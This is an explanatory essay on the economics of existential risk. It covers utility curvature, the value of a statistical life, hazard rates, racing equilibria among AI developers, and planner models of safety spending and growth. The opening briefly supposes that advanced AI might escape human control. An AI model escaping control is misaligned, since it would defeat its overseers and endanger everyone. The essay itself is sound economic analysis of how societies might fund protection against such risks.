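# Economic Growth, Existential Risk and the Shortfall in Competitive Spending on AI Safety

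## The question and the economic terms it needs

An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently wreck its civilisation. Nuclear war is the familiar example, and many researchers now add advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because people might misuse it or it might escape human control. Economists treat such dangers much as they treat road safety or medicine. Reducing the danger uses up resources that people could have enjoyed in some other way, so economists ask how much to spend. With AI, a few companies compete to build the most capable systems, while the danger falls on everyone. This raises the further question of how far these companies fall short of the safety that somebody acting for the whole of society would choose.

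Suppose a society produces $85,000 a year per person, roughly the American level, and faces a 1% chance of extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the budget c + x = y, which divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. Raising x lowers the chance of extinction but leaves less to consume. The fraction x/y is the society's safety share.

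Suppose everyone gives up $1,000 and the chance of extinction drops from 1% to 0.9%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much people value the $1,000 compared with a 0.1 percentage point higher chance of survival.

### Utility, curvature and the value of a life

Utility is a number that stands for how well off a person is, and marginal utility is the gain from one more unit of consumption. Marginal utility falls as people get richer. An extra $1,000 can mean a repaired car to someone who lives on $10,000 a year, but someone who lives on $1 million would hardly notice it. Curvature, written γ, measures how fast marginal utility falls. In the formula most of this literature uses, marginal utility equals c^(−γ), where c is consumption.

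With γ = 1, which economists call log utility, doubling a person's consumption halves how much an extra dollar is worth to them. With γ = 2, the value Jones uses, doubling consumption cuts that worth to a quarter. A tenfold rise in consumption cuts it to a tenth under log utility and to a hundredth with γ = 2.

The two cases also differ in how much welfare wealth can add. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. With γ = 2, utility is ū − 1/c, which rises towards the constant ū but never reaches it. If consumption today is 1, the first doubling provides half of all the welfare that growth could ever add. The constant ū doesn't affect ordinary decisions, because it is the same whatever people buy. It matters when death is a possible outcome, because it determines how much better it is to be alive than dead. Models of existential risk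 therefore need information about how people value their lives as well as money.

That fact usually comes from the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they pay $10 million and can expect one fewer death. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, about what US government agencies use when they weigh safety rules. In a model, it is the utility of a person's remaining life divided by the marginal utility of consumption, so it converts welfare into dollars.

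Jones multiplies this $10 million by 1% and gets $100,000 per person as the price worth paying to remove a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's output per person, but it protects all of a person's remaining life, perhaps forty years or more, and people could pay it off over a decade or two. The calculation applies a price for tiny risks to a much larger one. Each further dollar hurts more as people get poorer, so simple multiplication somewhat overstates what they would give up for a big reduction in risk.

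The society should take the bargain above, because cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about $10,000 to each person and costs $1,000. If a second $1,000 only lowered the risk from 0.9% to 0.895%, that cut would be worth $500, and the society should not buy it. In Jones's model, the best level of safety spending is where the last dollar spent on safety is worth the same as the last dollar of consumption. Valuing survival highly therefore does not justify a large budget unless the spending also reduces risk effectively.

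### Risk over time

In that example the danger comes once. Many models spread it over months or years and describe it by a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe occurs, given that it hasn't occurred yet. Cumulative risk is the probability that it occurs at any time in the period. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models a race between AI companies, gives the simple case of a 1% monthly hazard lasting a year. The monthly hazards add up to 0.12, but the probability of catastrophe is about 11%, because the catastrophe can strike in December only if it didn't strike in an earlier month. If H is the sum of the hazards, the cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−H).

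H and the probability are nearly equal when they are small but not when they are large, and a hazard rate can exceed 1. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a scenario in which the hazard rises to 1.20 a month. One month at that level would give a cumulative risk of about 70%, the same as ten years at 1% a month.

A policy can raise the hazard rate while lowering the cumulative risk. An annual hazard of 2% over ten years gives a cumulative risk of about 18%, while an annual hazard of 1% over thirty years gives about 26%. Someone who looks only at this year's hazard would pick the second path. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) build on this difference to ask whether faster technological development must make humanity less safe.

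Discounting means giving less weight to benefits the later they come. Jones multiplies by 0.99 for each year of delay, so a benefit ten years away counts for 90% of its value and one a century away for 37%. Gan has AI companies discount their profits at 3% a year, so a gain a century away counts for about 5%. Discounting can have opposing effects. It reduces the value placed on the long future that safety would protect, but it also makes companies impatient for the profits that AI would bring.

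A hazard rate lowers the value of future profits much as a discount rate does, since next year's profits are worth less if there may be no next year. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a dangerous technology, and it weights each date's profit by both a discount factor and the probability that no disaster has happened by then. A hazard of 1% a month shrinks the value of a distant profit exactly as much as a discount rate of 1% a month. The firms can change the hazard but not their own impatience, so even a purely selfish firm has some reason to be careful.

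### The planner and the race

A social planner is an imagined decision-maker with a single budget and no rivals, who chooses spending and speed to maximise the welfare of everyone included in the model. Jones's main case includes only people already alive. Other modellers include far more people, and their planners spend more.

Economists describe the outcome of choices among rivals, such as companies or governments, with the Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Imagine two developers who can each be careful or fast. If both are careful, each earns 10. If one is fast while the other is careful, the fast one earns 12 and the careful one 4. If both are fast, each earns 6, because the danger is higher and neither gets ahead. Each developer earns more by being fast whatever the other does, so both being fast is the only equilibrium. Both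 would prefer to earn 10, but neither can reach that outcome alone. A racing equilibrium in the AI literature is a state of this kind in which developers choose their speed or level of safety.

Fudenberg and Koh find that in a middle range of danger, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race and also an equilibrium for both to show restraint. What each firm does therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

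An equilibrium can be worse than the planner's choice when there is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on others and so doesn't affect the decision. Factory smoke is the textbook example. In AI, a developer that speeds up gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier, while much of the added danger falls on others. Gan calls this the hazard externality. With three companies in his model, each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Companies also hurry because of the contest incentive, the private gain from moving ahead of rivals for a prize that some developer would win anyway. Jones's model has no rival companies, but he closes his paper by noting "huge externalities" in what AI labs do, and he thinks the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

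This limits what we can learn about the future from a planner model. Leopold Aschenbrenner posted an early planner model of growth and extinction, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter there quoted an objection by Carl Shulman, who writes on catastrophic risk, that the model treats policy on existential risk as one collective decision by the whole world, which assumes away nearly all of the problem. Shulman argued that the same method applied to nuclear war would yield zero spending on detonating bombs and a world without nuclear arsenals. Actual states hold arsenals because they fear one another, and getting richer does not remove that fear.

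This objection seems right about using planner models to forecast, but it is much weaker against using them as a benchmark. Saying that AI developers spend too little on safety requires some account of what would be enough, and the planner's optimum provides one. It describes what a society would want if it could decide as one, and the gap between that and what its members actually do is what needs explaining.

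### Three benchmarks

Papers compare racing developers with different benchmarks, and often conflate three of them. Some use a single developer with no rivals. Others use a coordinated industry, in which all developers choose together to maximise their joint profits. Only some use a social planner.

These can be far apart, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose three developers would each lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe, and a safety measure would cut its probability by one percentage point. The planner counts only the roughly 340 million people who live in the United States, at Jones's $100,000 each.

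| Who decides | Whose losses count | Most they would pay for the measure |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three competing developers | Its own | $10 billion |
| A single developer that owns the whole market | Its own, now $3 trillion | $30 billion |
| A coordinated industry | Those of all three developers | $30 billion |
| A social planner | Those of US residents | $34 trillion |

On these figures, ending the competition would triple what the industry is willing to pay. The planner would still pay more than a thousand times as much as the coordinated industry. That remaining gap comes from the people who would die and who own no part of an AI company, rather than from racing. The real ratios are unknown, and the example leaves out the contest incentive, which would widen the gap between competing and coordinated developers.

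The single developer and the coordinated industry match in the table because the single developer takes over the entire market. They also match in the main version of Gan's model, where setting the number of companies to one gives the same stopping point as coordination among three. That result depends on the assumption that total danger at a given pace does not grow with the number of projects. If each project instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, a case Gan also considers, a lone developer creates a third of the danger that three would at the same pace, so it has less reason to slow down than a coordinated industry of three.

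A planner would not necessarily be more cautious than the industry in every respect. Gan points out that his coordinated industry leaves out both losses to outsiders and consumer surplus, which is what customers gain from a product beyond the price they pay. A planner who counts both has reason to go slower to protect outsiders, but also reason to get useful AI to customers sooner. When the possible loss is extinction, the outsiders' losses will usually outweigh the customers' gains, but that depends on the size of the risk. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also count only their own lost profits, and the two economists remark that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms cared about wider harm.

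A gap in AI safety can therefore be measured only against a stated benchmark. Gan calculates a 75% chance of catastrophe when companies race and 6% under a common rule. These figures measure the gap between racing companies and a coordinated industry, which is different from the gap between racing companies and a planner.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence on the risks of AI as slow to emerge and difficult to assess. There are no past cases of human extinction to count, so researchers have to work with indirect evidence. Theory can establish the direction of an effect and the conditions under which it holds. Fudenberg and Koh, for example, prove that restraint fails when the hazard is low enough and survives when it is high, but no one has measured the real hazard. Calibration, which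 means putting numbers into a model, can estimate the size of an effect, but the estimate is only as good as those numbers. In Jones's main case, the United States spends 15.8% of its output on AI safety, but this falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number is. In experiments, researchers can watch real people choose between private gain and shared safety, though the participants play for small sums and face no real danger. Spending records are the closest evidence to the actual industry, but while a company's accounts may show what it spent on safety last year, they don't show what it would have spent without rivals.

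## Why richer societies value safety more, and whether they have paid for it

Growth economists expect a richer society to spend a larger share of its income on safety, because the value of extra consumption falls faster than the value of extra life. This prediction depends heavily on γ, the curvature of the utility function, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Health spending fits the prediction well. But research on how people value their own survival mostly points to a lower γ than these models use, and the prediction would not hold at that lower value.

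### What a year of life is worth

The usual formula for the welfare a person gets from a year with consumption c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where death counts as zero. Marginal utility is c^(−γ), and dividing by it converts the year's welfare into goods:

u(c)/u′(c) = ūc^γ + c/(1−γ).

Dividing again by c gives the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption:

u(c)/(u′(c)c) = ūc^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ).

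This multiple can be well above 1 because the formula converts welfare into goods at the value of the last dollar a person spends. That dollar buys the least important thing they consume, whereas losing the whole year would also take away food and shelter.

If γ is above 1, the exponent γ − 1 is positive, so the multiple grows without limit as people get richer. The constant ū must be positive in this case, because the other term of the utility function is negative and life would otherwise be worse than death. If γ is below 1, the first term shrinks as consumption rises, and the multiple approaches 1/(1−γ). If γ equals 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use u(c) = ū + log c instead. The multiple is then ū + log c, which grows without limit but very slowly.

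Suppose that a year of life is now worth 4.5 years' consumption, and measure consumption so that today's level is 1. With γ = 2 the multiple is ūc − 1, so ū must be 5.5. Doubling consumption raises the multiple to 10. In goods, the value of the year rises from 4.5 to 20, about 4.4 times as much. The other two cases, with ū set to give the same starting point, look very different:

| Curvature | Multiple today | After consumption doubles | After it rises tenfold |
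|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Log utility (γ = 1) | 4.5 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 10 | 54 |

Economists summarise such a relationship by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. If consumption rises by 1%, marginal utility falls by γ%, so the value of anything measured in goods rises by γ%. A year of life also becomes more enjoyable, by 1% divided by the multiple, which is 4.5 in the example. The elasticity of the value of a life-year is therefore γ plus 1 divided by the multiple. With γ = 2, it starts at about 2.2 and falls towards 2 as consumption grows. In this model the elasticity is never lower than γ, so a measured elasticity gives an upper limit for γ.

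### The rise in health spending

Eighteen years before his paper on AI, Jones studied the same trade-off in medicine. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) asked whether the growth of American health spending was a sensible response to growing wealth. Between 1950 and 2000, health care rose from 5.2% to 15.4% of the country's spending, and life expectancy at birth rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years.

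In their simplest model, a person divides income between consumption c and health spending h. Health spending lengthens life, and lifetime welfare is the number of years lived multiplied by u(c). Welfare is highest when h/c equals the value of a life-year, measured in years of consumption, times the elasticity of life expectancy with respect to health spending. Suppose, with an invented figure, that 1% more health spending lengthens life by 0.04%. If a life-year is worth 4.5 years' consumption, h/c is 0.18 and health spending is about 15% of income. If it is worth 10 years' consumption, h/c is 0.4 and the share is about 29%. For the person in the example to consume twice as much as before and also spend this larger share on health, income has to rise about 2.4-fold.

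The share of income spent on health rises only if extra spending keeps extending life. If nobody could live past 100 whatever they spent, health spending would eventually stop growing. In Hall and Jones's model, the share therefore depends on how quickly the marginal utility of consumption falls compared with the returns to health spending. To estimate those returns, they used American death rates and health spending by age. They assumed that medical technology and spending together explain two-thirds of the fall in deaths other than accidents and homicides, and attributed the remaining third to causes such as better education, cleaner air and less smoking.

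With γ = 2, the optimal health share in their full model rises to more than 30% by 2050. With γ = 1.01, which is practically log utility, the optimal share falls slowly because diminishing returns in medicine dominate. Across their scenarios, the optimal share in 2050 ranges from 23% to 45%.

The close match between the model and actual spending in 2000 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on the assumed value of a statistical life. Hall and Jones set the constant ū so that this value was $3 million, near the bottom of the published range. With $5 million, the optimal health share in 2000 is 28%, almost double what Americans spent. The upward slope of the health share is more informative than its level, and it comes mainly from γ.

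What Americans paid at the margin is better evidence. Hall and Jones estimate that saving the life of one more person in their early forties cost $160,000 in 1950 and $1.9 million in 2000, after inflation. That cost grew 4.9% a year, while resources per person grew 2.3%. If Americans spent sensibly in both years, the value they placed on such a life rose about twice as fast as income. But the figures would instead reflect waste if insurance led them to buy treatment that was not worth its cost.

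Many health economists attribute the rising health share to new and expensive technology. Hall and Jones reply that nobody has to use a treatment just because it exists, and that its inventors must have expected it to be profitable. American insurance cannot fully explain the rise either, since the health share rose in nearly every advanced country, under very different systems. It is harder for Hall and Jones to explain why richer individuals within the United States do not spend a larger share of their income on health. They suspect that insurance hides the effect by limiting what individuals can choose. This is plausible, but it means that their best evidence comes from whole countries over time, where many other things changed too.

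The health share kept rising after their data ended. In a research summary also called *Life and Growth*, Jones put American health spending at more than 17% of output by the early 2010s, up from about 5% in 1960.

### Research that saves lives and research that ends them

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, extended the argument from how people spend money to what scientists work on. In the working paper of the same title, Jones (2013) begins with a "Russian roulette" model. Each generation lives for one period and decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a fraction g, but with a small probability π it kills everyone alive. Research is worth the gamble when, approximately,

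g > π/(1−π) × (value of a life-year as a multiple of consumption).

Suppose that research raises consumption by 2% and carries a 0.1% chance of disaster. The society should continue the research until the multiple reaches about 20. With γ = 2 and the starting point used earlier, this happens when consumption is a little under four times today's level, and research then stops for good. Under log utility, research also stops eventually, but only after consumption has risen several million-fold. If γ is below 1, the multiple never grows large, and a society that finds the gamble worthwhile when it is rich will keep taking it.

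An early draft, Jones (2010), replaces the yes-or-no decision with a choice of how fast to grow, where faster growth is more dangerous. With γ at 1 or more, each generation chooses slower growth than the one before, until growth and the deaths it causes both reach zero. Jones also distinguishes dangers that strike individuals separately and kill a predictable fraction of people, as asbestos and lead paint did, from those that strike everyone at once, as a nuclear war could. With the second kind, a society with γ below 1 grows exponentially until the disaster, which is certain to happen eventually.

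Most dangerous inventions have safer alternatives, and much research saves lives. The main model in the 2013 working paper therefore has two kinds of ideas, for consumption goods and for life-saving goods such as vaccines, seatbelts and filters for power stations. Ordinary technology does no harm in this model. The death rate is h^(−β), where h is life-saving goods per person and β measures how strongly deaths respond to them. The planner divides scientists and workers between the two sectors.

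Each life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, at a rate that depends on γ − 1, but the number of deaths left to prevent falls at a rate that depends on β. If γ is greater than 1 + β, the shares of scientists and workers who serve consumption shrink towards zero. If γ is less than 1 + β, the life-saving sector's shares shrink instead. Both sectors keep a constant share only when the two are exactly equal. Log utility (γ = 1) ends growth in the roulette model, but here it shifts resources towards consumption.

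Safety slows consumption growth in this model without stopping it. When γ is greater than 1 + β, long-run consumption growth as a fraction of its feasible rate is

[1 + β(1+k)] / [1 + (γ−1)(1+k)],

where k is the ratio of feasible growth per person to population growth. With k = 1, β = 0.25 and γ = 2, consumption grows at half the feasible rate. Over the range of values that Jones considers plausible, the fraction runs from 33% to 79%, with an average of 56%. Total output per person still grows at the full feasible rate in the long run, because life-saving goods count as output.

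Growth stops in the roulette model because each advance brings its own risk, so a society that wants no risk has to stop advancing. Growth only slows in the two-sector model because the death rate depends on how much protection people have, and they can keep buying more. Jones admits that economists have little information about which model is closer to the truth. AI could plausibly fit either one, and the right policy would differ a great deal between them.

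Environmental economists had already found a similar slowdown. Stokey (1998) treated pollution as a harm that people weigh separately from their consumption. Jones explains that when γ exceeds 1, the welfare people can gain from growing consumption has an upper limit. They therefore become willing to give up some consumption for a cleaner environment, and consumption grows more slowly than it otherwise would. Jones considers death instead of pollution, which makes the level of utility matter as well as its slope.

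Research has shifted toward health, as the two-sector model implies it should when γ is high. Health's share of American research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to around 25% in 2007. Across eight large rich countries, it rose from about 9% in 1991 to 16% in 2006. Medical equipment and drugs accounted for about 4% of patents granted in the United States in 1963 and more than 13% in 1999. Jones estimates β by dividing the yearly fall in death rates, 1.2%, by the growth in health spending, 4.1%, which gives 0.29. This assumes that medicine caused the whole fall, so the true figure is probably lower, and a γ above about 1.3 would be enough for resources to shift toward life-saving in the model.

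Jones notes two limits to this evidence. Researchers may be following health budgets that grew for some other reason. Health spending is also only a rough measure of spending to save lives, since it includes cosmetic surgery and knee replacements but leaves out safer roads and fences around swimming pools.

### How fast the value of life rises with income

The γ of about 2 in these models comes largely from research on saving, financial markets and labour supply. A more direct check is how the value of a statistical life changes as people get richer. In the model, this elasticity has to be greater than 1 for life to gain value relative to consumption, and with γ = 2 it should be a little above 2.

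Hall and Jones cited two studies which found that the value of life rises roughly twice as fast as income. One, by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, followed American wages from 1940 to 1980. The other, *Survival is a Luxury Good*, was an unpublished paper on Taiwan from 2000 by James Hammitt and two colleagues. *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022), which appears to be the final version of that paper, concludes instead that the value of life rises no faster than income, an elasticity of at most 1.

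Economists can estimate the value people place on safety from the extra pay that workers receive in dangerous jobs. In Taiwan between 1982 and 1997, pay was roughly 1% to 7% higher for each additional yearly death per 10,000 workers, and this premium grew over the period. The implied value of a statistical life rose about fivefold, while household earnings rose by 60% and output per person rose about two and a half times. A simple comparison of these figures gives an income elasticity between 2 and 5.

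The simple comparison is flawed because workers choose their jobs. As Taiwan grew richer, the jobs on offer changed and workers moved into safer ones, so the average premium reflects both what people would pay for safety and which jobs they took. Hammitt and colleagues first predicted the risk each worker would choose from characteristics such as age, schooling and household income. They then estimated the price of safety at that level of risk in that year's job market, and found that its elasticity with respect to household income was between 0.65 and 0.91.

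Other researchers had mostly found similar values. Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The value of a statistical life*, reviewed more than 60 studies of fatal risk from ten countries and found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used surveys asking people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, and found about 1 in poorer countries and 0.55 in richer ones. Hammitt and colleagues also describe two exceptions. Kniesner and colleagues (2010) estimated 1.4 from wages, with higher elasticities among poorer workers, and surveys in the Chinese city of Chengdu in 2005 and 2016 imply an elasticity of 3.

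| Study | Evidence | Income elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Aldy | Review of wage studies, ten countries | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Masterman and Viscusi | Surveys, richer countries | 0.55 |
| Masterman and Viscusi | Surveys, poorer countries | 1.0 |
| Hammitt and colleagues | Taiwan, allowing for job choice | 0.65 to 0.91 |
| Kniesner and colleagues | Wages | 1.4 |
| Costa and Kahn | US wages over time, 1940–1980 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
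| Hammitt and colleagues | Taiwan over time, simple comparison | 2 to 5 |
| Chengdu surveys | Same city over time, 2005 and 2016 | 3.0 |

Studies that follow one population over time find high elasticities, while most of those that compare people or countries find low ones. The first group looks more relevant to growth theory, which is about change over time. But Costa and Kahn's method has the same problem with job choice that Hammitt and colleagues corrected.

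With the corrected elasticity of 0.91, a 60% rise in household income would raise the value of life by about half, but in Taiwan it rose fivefold. Most of that rise must therefore have come from something else. Hammitt and colleagues mention an ageing workforce and firms in declining industries having to pay more to keep their staff as possible causes. We don't know whether such changes would accompany growth elsewhere. On balance, the evidence favours an elasticity of 1 or less, but not conclusively.

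Even when the income elasticity is below 1, people value safety more as they get richer. With an elasticity of 0.8, a society that doubles its income would pay about 74% more for the same reduction in risk. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) puts the average value of a statistical life at $107,000 in the poorest group of countries and $6.4 million in the richest.

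A lower figure removes the reason for safety's share of income to rise. If the elasticity is 0.8 and a life-year is worth 4.5 years' consumption, γ is about 0.58. Doubling consumption then lowers the value of a life-year to about 4 years' consumption, and the health share in the earlier example falls from 15% to 14%. In the roulette model, growth no longer makes people want to stop. The later theory of an existential risk Kuznets curve, in which danger rises with technology and then falls as a richer society buys more safety, would also lose much of its basis. A society might still raise its safety share because the danger had grown or protection had become more effective. Similarly, new treatments that made life expectancy more responsive to spending could explain the rising health share without a high γ.

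The low estimates also conflict with estimates of people's aversion to financial risk, which corresponds to γ in these models. Hammitt and colleagues note that standard theory requires the elasticity to exceed this aversion, but estimates of the aversion start at around 1, and many are above 5. The contradiction disappears if workers can vary their hours, or if consumption and work are linked closely enough. Otherwise, the same simple formula can't describe both how people treat financial risk and how they value their lives. The planner models use it for both, so their conclusion that safety's share should rise with wealth is less secure than the algebra makes it look.

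### Pollution and regulation

Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, looks beyond medicine in *When Technology Goes Bad*. He defines safety technology as anything that lowers the danger to people but adds less to growth than ordinary inventions do, from seatbelts and parachutes to carbon capture and research on aligning AI with human interests. He finds that drugs and medical devices have grown from about 2% of American patents to over 10%, by a somewhat different count from Jones's. Since 1981, governments in most of the countries he shows have also shifted their non-military research budgets towards health and the environment.

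The largest change is in regulation. Clancy reports an estimate by Singla (2023) that the yearly cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules rose from almost nothing in 1970 to $1 trillion in 2018, roughly 5% of the country's output. Singla used software to read the cost assessments that the law requires for major rules. Businesses bear these costs, so they don't appear in any safety budget. The estimate also doesn't measure how much safety the money bought.

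Pollution offers a test of whether the danger itself eventually falls. According to the environmental Kuznets curve, pollution rises while a poor country industrialises and falls once it is rich enough to want cleaner surroundings. Annual carbon dioxide emissions in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have started to fall, as the curve implies, and Clancy expects the richest countries to lead in climate research. But he notes that wealth may not be the only cause, because evidence of harm from climate change grew over the same years. He also thinks it far from clear that emissions are falling fast enough to prevent major damage. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so the danger can keep rising for decades after annual emissions peak.

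Societies also do not necessarily clean up on their own as they get richer. Clancy describes a model by Acemoglu and colleagues (2012) in which inventors work on fossil fuels because that is what most customers buy. Fossil fuels therefore keep improving and renewable energy falls further behind. Without government action, this ends in climate catastrophe however rich the society becomes, even though wealth gives it the means to clean up. A carbon tax combined with research subsidies can reverse the process, and if renewable energy is a good enough substitute, the government can eventually withdraw both. Waiting makes the switch more expensive.

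### Buying safety for oneself and for everyone

A patient who pays for heart surgery gets the benefit personally, but someone who pays to reduce extinction risk shares the benefit with everyone else. In the earlier example, each American gives up $1,000 and the chance of extinction falls by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth about $10,000 to each of them. If only one of the 340 million people pays $1,000, and risk falls in proportion to the money, the improvement is worth about three thousandths of a cent to that person. The payment would still be a bargain for the country as a whole, but someone who cared only about their own survival would keep the money, even with ten times the income.

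The growth of health spending is therefore evidence of what people want, but it is little evidence of whether they can organise themselves to get it. Jones explicitly sets this coordination problem aside, though he mentions that safety may involve externalities, especially for existential risks. The planner in his model buys protection for everyone from a common budget.

Safety rules and public medical research are closer to the case of existential risk, because governments impose or finance them for whole populations. They show that a rich country can pay for shared protection within its borders. Climate change is closer still, since each country bears the cost of its own emissions cuts while the whole world benefits, but the record on climate is much less encouraging.

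Medicine also has the advantage of feedback, since doctors see which patients die and a society can learn what works and spend accordingly. Efforts to prevent human extinction have no such feedback, so people might value survival exactly as the theory assumes and still spend too little, because they underestimate the danger or don't know what would reduce it.

Nuclear weapons are the nearest thing to a historical precedent, and they don't fit well with the idea that societies become safer as they grow richer. Humanity acquired the means to destroy itself only after a long period of growth. Clancy thinks the danger has since declined, but more because of politics than because anyone invented better protection. Most of that improvement would not have shown up in figures on safety spending.

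## Planner models of growth and lifetime existential risk

A society can care more about survival as it gets richer and still become less safe, because new technology may add danger faster than people buy protection. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) asked whether protection eventually catches up, and how much danger people live through before it does. He and the economist Philip Trammell later reworked the answer in a paper of the same title, concluding that faster growth can improve humanity's chance of lasting survival even when it makes the near future more dangerous. Part of this result is simple arithmetic, since faster growth can shorten the dangerous period. The rest depends on societies buying more safety as they get richer, which is much less certain.

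### Consumption, safety and the hazard rate

In a September 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner divides the economy into a sector that produces things people enjoy and a sector that produces protection, such as pollution control, nuclear treaties and laboratory containment. Each sector has workers, who make the goods, and scientists, whose ideas increase how much each worker can make. A planner decides how many people become scientists and how to divide scientists and workers between the sectors. New ideas get harder to find, so long-run growth depends on a growing population to supply more scientists.

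The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is the world's total consumption, H is its total safety output and δ̄ is a constant. If consumption rises by 1%, the hazard rises by ε%. If safety output rises by 1%, the hazard falls by β%. Aschenbrenner uses totals because the climate responds to the whole world's emissions and not to emissions per person. In Jones's two-sector model of life-saving research, by contrast, consumption did no harm and protection per person was what counted.

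If the whole economy doubles and the fraction that goes to safety stays the same, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(ε−β). With Aschenbrenner's illustrative values, ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, it rises by about 7%. If the two values were swapped, it would fall by about 7%. The difference ε − β is the scale effect, which Aschenbrenner describes as a measure of how fragile the world is.

### Three possible futures

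If ε is smaller than β, growth makes the world safer even if society never raises the fraction it spends on safety. The hazard falls exponentially, so its sum over all future years is finite and lasting survival is possible. This holds for any curvature γ.

If ε is larger than β, a society with a fixed safety share is doomed, because its hazard keeps growing. It can still save itself by moving more and more of its workers and scientists into safety. A planner will do this fast enough if γ is above 1 and

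(ε − β)/β < αλ/(1−φ).

The right-hand side measures how productive research is, as the long-run percentage rise in output per person when the population grows by 1%. It depends on how much ideas raise output (α), how much adding scientists speeds up research (λ) and how much old ideas help people find new ones (φ).

This condition comes from the case where nearly everyone already works on safety and consumption per person stays constant. A 1% larger population raises the hazard by (ε − β)% through the scale effect. It also leads to better safety technology, which lowers the hazard by β times αλ/(1−φ) percent. The hazard can fall as the population grows only if the reduction is larger than the increase.

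If the inequality is reversed, catastrophe is eventually certain whatever society does. Halting population growth would not help, because safety research would also stall and the hazard would stay constant. People could contain the danger by consuming less and less forever, but life would eventually become so miserable that extinction would be preferable.

| Scale effect | Fixed safety share | Planner with γ of 1 or less | Planner with γ above 1 |
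|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (ε < β) | Survival possible | Survival possible | Survival possible |
| Positive but moderate | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Survival possible |
| Too large for research to offset | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

"Survival possible" means only that the probability is above zero.

Aschenbrenner argues that ε is probably larger than β. Over the past century, output and man-made danger seem to have grown, while the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen from almost nothing. If danger grew despite the larger safety share, scale must increase danger. However, he found no good data on safety spending in this broad sense, and the size of the danger is also a guess.

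He also finds the hopeless case "surprisingly possible". Published estimates put αλ/(1−φ) between 0.5 and 2. At 0.5, an ε of 0.75 with a β below 0.5 makes catastrophe certain. He concentrates on the moderate case partly because it seems most likely to him and partly because nobody's choices would matter in the hopeless one. The second reason is a sensible one for studying the moderate case, but it isn't evidence that we live in it.

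### The existential risk Kuznets curve

Aschenbrenner simulates the moderate case with γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 2% and a present-day hazard of 0.1% a year. The hazard figure is a common benchmark in this literature, not a measurement. The simulated hazard rises for centuries and then falls towards zero. He calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve for pollution.

While people are poor, nearly everyone produces consumption goods. As they get richer, the planner moves first workers and then scientists into safety. The scale effect still outweighs the added safety for a while, and the risk curve turns down only once safety grows fast enough to overcome it.

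The curve gives an economic reason to believe in a "time of perils", the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase for a uniquely dangerous period that humanity has to get through. We may be advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. Aschenbrenner adds that an impatient public would choose the rising danger even with perfect institutions, because consumption matters more to people while they are poor, so the danger need not be a sign of bad government.

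In this simulation, humanity has a 19.3% chance of surviving indefinitely. Aschenbrenner then lets the population grow at 2% a year instead of 1% for thirty years, which leaves the economy permanently larger. The chance of survival rises to 20.8%. For hundreds of years the hazard is higher than it would have been, and people alive at the time would conclude that faster growth had made the world more dangerous. But society also gets rich and turns to safety sooner, so the total risk over all time is lower.

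A temporary population boom lowers the chance of survival if it leaves the population no larger in the end. When the population grows at 2% for forty years and then not at all for forty years, it reaches the same size as it would have without the boom, but the chance of survival falls by 0.17 percentage points. This is because the boom raises danger for a while without making society richer and safer any sooner.

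Aschenbrenner acknowledges that such a curve is very hard to test. It stretches over hundreds or thousands of years, so a record of steadily rising danger is equally consistent with this curve and with one that never turns down.

### Time spent in danger

In the December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a much simpler model, in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Society passes through each level once, so the cumulative hazard is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels.

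State risk is the danger of having a technology at a given level. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since each year they exist brings another chance of war. Transition risk is the danger of moving to a new level, such as by running an experiment whose result nobody can predict. Speed affects these risks very differently.

Suppose humanity has to pass through three levels of technology, spending ten years at each, before it reaches a safe one. The annual hazard is 0.2% at the lowest level, 1% at the middle level and 0.4% at the highest. Over thirty years these hazards add up to 0.16, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe. If technology advances twice as fast, humanity spends five years at each level. The cumulative hazard halves to 0.08, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 8%.

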